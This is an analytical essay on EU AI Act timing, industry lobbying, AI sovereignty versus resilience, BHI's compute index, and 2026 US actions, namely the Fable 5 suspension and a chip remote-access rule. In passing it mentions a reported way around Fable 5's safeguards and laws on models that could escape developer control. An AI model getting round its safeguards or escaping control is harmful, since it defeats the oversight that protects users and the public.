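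The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify software that ranks job candidates as high-risk, even if recruiters can overrule it. One example is a tool that could exclude candidates of a certain gender, much as Amazon's hiring tool did.

The prediction about certification was wrong. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the provider of a credit-scoring system (here, the bank that develops it) carries out the conformity assessment itself, with no outside body involved, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps, in which the provider checks its own quality management system, compares the technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and verifies its design and development process.

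The 2021 proposal was somewhat closer to BHI's prediction, because it made the check on a bank's credit-scoring system part of the bank supervisor's regular reviews. The Commission can also later require outside assessment. For systems that keep learning, Article 43 resembles the FDA's approach to medical devices, because changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't require a new one.

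Self-assessment means the bank does not have to wait for an outside assessor. It does less to build public trust, because the company that profits from the system also declares it compliant.

### Whether early preparation paid

The high-risk rules still don't apply. They were due to cover uses such as lending and hiring from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) dates its entry into force to 27 July, six days before the deadline. The timetable is now:

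| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on unacceptable uses |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including disclosure of chatbots |
| 2 December 2026 | Further bans added by the Omnibus |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring and hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

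The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, says that late technical standards and late preparations by national governments made the burden heavier than expected. The Commission had requested the standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk came out on 19 May 2026, as William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* notes, less than three months before the original deadline.

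A company that acted on the 2023 advice immediately would have built its high-risk procedures without standards or guidelines, for a deadline that was later extended by 16 months. Competitors that had done nothing got the same extension and can now work from clearer instructions. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks were pleased with the extra time, although they still had to start telling customers about chatbots in August.

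Other preparation kept its value. A bank needs a list of its AI systems, records of how it tested them and a named person in charge of each, both to answer customers' requests for explanations under the GDPR and to check that it has no banned uses. The Omnibus also did not remove the high-risk duties. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and complains that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. If so, much of the early work will be useful in December 2027.

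Preparation was therefore most useful where several laws required the same thing, and least useful where companies guessed at the details of an unfinished law. Meissner notes that a huge company can hire ten lawyers for compliance and a small one can't, so BHI's unified framework is easier for a multinational to adopt. Rulf and colleagues don't compare companies that prepared early with those that waited.

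### Helping to write the rules

Businesses complained about the cost of the Act before the EU delayed it, and some may have gained more from lobbying than others did from preparing to comply. BHI's authors encourage companies to take part in rule-making. Candelon and colleagues want them to "help design regulations that will expand the use of AI", and call the outcome a win for both sides. Rulf and colleagues argue more convincingly that companies know how their systems work and what a rule would cost. They cite a BCG survey of 600 established companies, in which 61% reported a lack of necessary regulation on AI.

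Companies can also use that knowledge to bend the rules in their favor. An official who relies on a bank's estimate of compliance costs can't easily tell whether the bank has inflated it. Applicants whom a credit model might wrongly reject have no comparable figures to offer.

The BCG Henderson Institute concedes much of this in the report on its 2024 dinner. It accepts that dominant companies might steer industry-led rules towards their own interests, that companies have more of the relevant talent than governments, and that corporate funding can compromise the academics regulators rely on for neutral advice. Laws made without industry can also fail. The report mentions New York City's requirement to audit AI hiring tools, which a loophole has substantially undermined. Lucas Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Employers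 had wide discretion over whether the law covered their tools.

The report proposes "adaptive coalitions" of companies, governments, academics and civil society. It draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who described how separate bodies at different levels can make and enforce rules together based on shared values. Members would build consensus through repeated discussion, as the organisations that run the internet do. Companies would share data on how well the rules work, and regulators would use it to revise them. Britain's financial regulator already does something similar in its sandbox for financial technology firms.

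Coalitions could give officials better information, but the report doesn't explain who decides when members disagree. Ostrom is best known for studying people who shared a fishery or an irrigation system and suffered themselves if the rules failed. When a lender's AI goes wrong, however, much of the harm falls on applicants, who may also be missing from the discussion. The dinner's guests included executives from Lockheed Martin and the defence company RTX, but nobody representing a trade union or a consumer group. A coalition would be safer if the regulator kept the final decision, published what companies told it and paid for independent expertise. The report's proposal for public research facilities, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, would help provide that expertise.

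California and New York have meanwhile passed laws for developers of the most powerful AI models, a group that BHI's advice hardly addresses. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control, and must report serious safety incidents. None of the seven steps or four actions deals with dangers on this scale. A bank that only uses such a model has no duties as a developer under either law, but it can read the developer's published plan and ask about past incidents before connecting the model to its own systems.

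## AI sovereignty and AI resilience

A company that builds on an American AI model depends on the US government as well as the developer, because the government can order the developer to stop serving it. Since 2024, BHI has written about what companies and governments can do about this dependence. Much of the argument is about what "AI sovereignty" means.

An AI service runs on a stack of four layers: specialised chips, the cloud data centres that house them, the models, and the applications people see. A country that was sovereign in the strongest sense would own all four, but not even the United States does. American companies design the leading AI chips, but TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them with machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and South Korea supplies about 80% of the high-bandwidth memory used with them.

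A government can instead try to control some of the layers, as Europe does by supporting the French model developer Mistral. Gerut (2026) points out in *‘Getting control where we can’* that most of Europe's AI chips still come from the United States. The least ambitious goal is for a country's businesses and public bodies to have reliable use of AI under the country's own laws, whoever owns the technology. This is roughly what BHI calls AI resilience. A country can achieve one of these goals without another, for example by owning a national model that hardly anyone uses, or by using AI everywhere while owning almost none of it.

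### The six-enabler index

BHI compares countries on six "enablers" of AI supply. The current version, which Lang, Duranton and colleagues (2026), in *The Great Divide*, published in June, has 19 indicators:

| Enabler | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Capital | Venture funding; research spending and capital expenditure of the largest technology companies; investing power of sovereign wealth and public pension funds |
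| Talent | Shares of the top 2,000 researchers and top 300 institutions; number of AI specialists |
| Intellectual property | Two measures of highly cited papers; notable models; capability of the best models; number and quality of patents |
| Data | Mobile-broadband subscriptions; affordability of mobile data |
| Energy | Industrial electricity price; wait to connect a data centre to the grid |
| Compute | Data centre capacity; access to the best AI chips |

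On most indicators, the leading country scores 1 and each other country scores its own figure divided by the leader's, so a country with half as many top researchers as the leader gets 0.5. BHI then averages the indicators within each enabler, except for data, where it multiplies them. It does not adjust for population, because it thinks scale decides who can supply AI.

The compute score has serious problems. At the end of 2025 the United States had at least 50 gigawatts of data-centre capacity and China had 31, which gives China a capacity score of about 0.62. But data centres also run email, shopping sites and other ordinary software. In a footnote, Lang and colleagues cite an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that the United States has eight times as much AI computing power as China, which would give China 0.125.

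They explain that no comparable figures on AI capacity exist for every country, which is a fair reason to use total capacity in a ranking. But it doesn't justify their statement that China "has continued to close the gap on compute power". Their only AI-specific figure is for a single date, so it can't show a trend, and it shows a much wider gap than total capacity does.

Access to chips makes up the other half of the score. A country with no formal barriers gets 1, and one under export controls gets 0.75 or 0.5, depending on how strict they are. If the EU faces no barriers, the scores come out like this:

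| | US | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre capacity | 50 GW | 31 GW | 12 GW |
| Capacity score | 1 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| Chip access score | 1 | 0.5 or 0.75 | 1 |
| Compute score | 1 | 0.56 or 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Compute score using AI computing power | 1 | 0.31 or 0.44 | no figure |

Averaging treats chips and data centres as substitutes, although a country needs both. A country with no data centres would score 0.5 if it could buy chips freely, and the EU might outrank China with less than half of China's capacity.

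The scoring has also changed. In BCG's 2024 report, the compute score included a third indicator, access to second-tier chips, on which every country scored 1. A country facing any restriction on the best chips scored 0 for access to them. China had about 20 gigawatts to America's 45, so it would have scored 0.48 overall. Under the same rules it would score 0.54 in 2026, compared with 0.56 or 0.69 under the new ones. Some of that difference may be justified, because the United States has allowed more high-end chips into China. But even the growth from 20 to 31 gigawatts is uncertain, because the 2024 figure for China measured demand for data centres and the 2026 figure measures capacity.

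In *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, a report from the Brookings Institution and the Brussels think tank CEPS, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) place the EU alongside the United States and China as a broad leader, because at least one member state is strong in almost every layer they examine. BHI instead looks at how large each strength is and calls the EU a middle power.

### From new suppliers to two stacks

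In 2024 BHI was fairly hopeful about these middle powers. BCG's report argued that the EU, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Japan and South Korea might supply generative AI to their regions or even the world. Mistral was the best example of European countries combining their strengths, since it designed its models in France, trained them on Italian supercomputers and ran them largely from Swedish data centres. The report advised companies to use models from different places.

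By March 2026 the emphasis had moved to using AI. Lang, Langione and colleagues (2026), in *For Most Countries, AI Sovereignty Is an Illusion. Resilience Is Real*, argue that only a few superpowers and middle powers could sustain a sovereignty strategy, and that owning the full stack is out of reach even for most of those. They give three examples of countries concentrating on one layer:

- In Australia, the start-up Maincode built a national language model called Matilda. Its backers now accept that it needs foreign partners and foreign training data to keep up.
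- India assembled 62,000 AI chips for public use. Microsoft alone reportedly bought about 485,000 in 2024.
- Germany offered Intel nearly €10 billion towards a €30 billion chip factory in Magdeburg, and Intel cancelled it to save money.

India's case is the most persuasive because it shows the difference in scale even when a programme goes well. Magdeburg is a poor test of sovereignty, since an American company would have owned the factory. Matilda was a private project, so it is little evidence of what a determined government could do.

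In June, *The Great Divide* made the harsher forecast that the American and Chinese stacks are becoming incompatible and other countries may have to choose between them. It was less optimistic partly because of the gap in funding. American start-ups have raised about $380 billion in AI venture capital since 2023, and Mistral's revenue, valuation and total funding are each about 2% of OpenAI's. But Mistral's models are only three to ten months behind the best, which is close enough for a lot of office work.

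The evidence of incompatibility is strongest for chips. Most software written for Nvidia's chips would need rewriting to run on Huawei's. Companies working in both the US and China already need two systems. Apple, for example, uses Alibaba's AI in China and OpenAI's elsewhere. But most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, so a company in a third country can still run Chinese AI on American chips. Lang and colleagues accept that mixing American and Chinese technology remains manageable outside the superpowers "for now", so two separate stacks are still only a prediction there.

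They also misstate BHI's earlier view, writing that in late 2024 it had argued that China had "effectively reached parity" with the United States on model performance. The 2024 report said Chinese models had substantially narrowed the gap and had closed it only on Chinese-language tests.

### What BHI means by resilience

After studying AI policies in more than 30 countries, BHI divided resilience into four components. Lang and colleagues illustrate them with cases such as these:

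- Infrastructure: India's central bank required companies in 2018 to store payments data in the country. That created demand for local data centres, and Google has since committed about $15 billion to an AI hub there.
- Trust and values: Singapore offers a free toolkit, AI Verify, for testing AI systems, and ran a pilot in which 34 organisations tested real applications.
- Adoption: Brazil is spending about $4.3 billion through 2028. Around 65% of it helps businesses adopt AI and train their workers.
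- Partnerships: Spain is working with IBM on models in Spanish and the country's other official languages, to run under national rules.

These policies could help people use AI, but using more of it can make a country more dependent on foreign suppliers. Google controls the Indian hub and IBM supplies the Spanish technology, so both projects add to American influence while keeping data and processing at home. BHI's definition of resilience includes minimising strategic dependencies but gives no way to measure them. A simple measure would be how long hospitals, banks and ministries could keep working if a foreign supplier withdrew.

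Lang and colleagues recommend three principles for companies. *Redundancy* means having a fallback, such as a contract with a second model provider. *Modularity* means building applications so that a company can replace one part, such as the model, without rewriting the rest. *Heterogeneity* means choosing fallbacks that don't share the same risks. Lang and colleagues warn that some of these measures will stop working if the two stacks separate completely. US government actions tested the advice twice in 2026.

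### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied to foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company had to disable both models for all customers at once. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It replied that the method had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

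The government lifted the controls on 30 June, the day BHI published *The Great Divide*, and Fable returned the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies had been allowed to use Mythos the week before. The order posed a greater risk to foreign companies than to American ones, although both lost access at first.

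Redundancy would have worked reasonably well because Anthropic's other models stayed available. A customer could have gone back to an older one that evening, with some loss of capability. Modularity would have determined how much work the switch took.

A second American provider gives less protection than it seems to. The German broadcaster DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. A customer of both companies would still have had their older models, but couldn't have relied on either company for its newest.

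An open-weight model on the company's own servers would have been the safest fallback, because no supplier can switch it off. But BHI's 2024 report noted that such models take more staff and computing power to maintain. For most companies, losing one model for less than three weeks would probably cost less than keeping a private replacement ready, so a private replacement makes sense mainly for work that can't stop.

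Even with the right fallback, a company might not know which of its employees could legally use its main model, because the order depended on who was using it. The three principles don't cover this problem. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

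### The November rule on chips

The United States already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent them in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is the equivalent of about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that already meet it have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

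The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The stated reason is a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" to unauthorised destinations (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Qualifying customers with American headquarters are exempt.

Two of BHI's examples of resilience, Singapore and Brazil, are on that list. Singapore's testing toolkit and Brazil's business grants are as useful as before. But about a quarter of Brazil's programme pays for infrastructure, including better supercomputing centres, which may now need American permission for their chips. The exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones in all five countries. BHI recommends local clouds as a way to diversify, but the rule makes them harder to expand in those countries.

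The rule exposes a weakness in BHI's example of heterogeneity, which pairs a closed American model with an open-weight one that the company hosts itself. If both run on Nvidia chips, they share a supplier and a regulator. Chips already in use will generally keep working, so the immediate danger is being unable to add capacity. A European manufacturer renting space in Malaysia could face this problem just because its data centre also serves a large Chinese customer. The manufacturer should ask who else the operator serves and check each layer of its fallback separately.

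### Candelon on Europe's second chance

Candelon did not co-write the two 2026 BCG articles that made the claims about resilience and incompatible stacks, and he is more optimistic about Europe. In March 2026, he and colleagues argued that the next wave of AI will matter most in factories, laboratories, hospitals and energy systems. They think Europe has plenty of scientific talent, industrial knowledge and links between sectors, and that these will matter more than computing power in those settings.

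The EU has a strong base, by their figures. It accounts for 22% of citations of AI research, compared with 17% for the United States, and produces 2.2 million STEM graduates a year, compared with 1.4 million in the United States. Its manufacturers generate €2.5 trillion in value added. They could become customers for AI start-ups and eventually buy them, so founders wouldn't have to sell to a large American technology company.

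Money is the main obstacle. In 2023, AI venture investment came to about $68 billion in the United States and $8 billion in the EU. In 2024, American start-ups received roughly 74% of the world's venture funding for AI and European ones about 12%. Candelon and colleagues nevertheless think Europe's companies could win more than 25% of the next AI market, "in line with its research and industrial contributions". That would be double Europe's share of funding and slightly more than its share of research, and they don't show how they calculated the 25% figure.

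China is a bigger problem for the argument than the United States is. The column acknowledges that China may be the stronger competitor in industrial AI, but compares Europe mostly with America. Lang and colleagues report that China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and produces about a third of the most-cited AI papers. Europe's factories generate valuable data. BHI's index would not capture it because the index measures data through mobile subscriptions. But Candelon and colleagues admit that Europe has "barely begun" to turn this data into AI companies.

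Candelon has been making a similar case for years. *Europe is missing out on the A.I. revolution* (Candelon and Charme di Carlo, 2020) warned of "grave consequences" if Europe failed to digitise its industry with AI, but said it could still catch up. Fortune also lists a January 2021 column he wrote with Akhil Puri and Shameen Prashantham on business strategy as China and the West "decouple". That July, *China's business 'ecosystems' are helping it win the global A.I. race* (Candelon, Jacobides and colleagues, 2021) credited groups of connected Chinese companies with helping the country pull ahead. Europe already had its industrial strengths in 2020, so to argue convincingly that it has a second chance, one needs to explain why companies will use them better this time.

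Candelon, Evgeniou and the writer Thomas Ramge could all benefit if investors agree with their column. Candelon works in private equity, and the other two co-founded eurx.ai, an initiative for European AI start-ups. Evgeniou also co-founded NoesysAI, which advises companies on AI strategy.

### Where a country should seek control

Tanner and colleagues largely agree with BHI that almost no country can own the full stack. They recommend "managed interdependence", in which a government maps what it depends on at each layer, diversifies its suppliers and insists on technical standards that make switching easier. They think most countries have more room for control in applications, because chips and frontier models belong to a few very rich companies. That supports Candelon's interest in industrial uses. Brookings receives donations from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TSMC, all of which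 could lose business if countries built their own stacks, though the report says donations didn't influence its findings.

In *‘Sovereign AI’ is political branding*, Benaich (2025) agrees that independence is an illusion. He points to the UAE's $20 billion Stargate project, which its backers call sovereign although it relies on American chips and software. He argues that rivals overtake national models too quickly for ownership to matter, so governments should invest lower in the stack, in expert data, open-source tools and "good enough" chips. Benaich founded the investment firm Air Street Capital, and a technology investor might back companies that make these things. The Fable suspension also weakens his case against national models, because an older model that a country can run itself is more useful than a better one it can't access.

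In *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice*, written five days after that suspension, Gomez (2026) treats it as proof that renting AI is dangerous. He proposes that a country should control how its model behaves and when it changes, keep outsiders from accessing its data and systems, and be able to continue if a supplier shuts down its service. Gomez runs Cohere, which sells models that customers host themselves, so his criteria closely match his own product. Cohere's customers still need chips, which the United States can restrict.

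His tests are still more demanding than BHI's idea of resilience, and easier to check. Google's hub in India would keep data in the country, but it would fail his tests if Google could shut it down from abroad. Spain's project would pass the last test only if the models could keep running without IBM. A government could write that test into its contracts by requiring the supplier to disconnect for a week before the system goes into full use.
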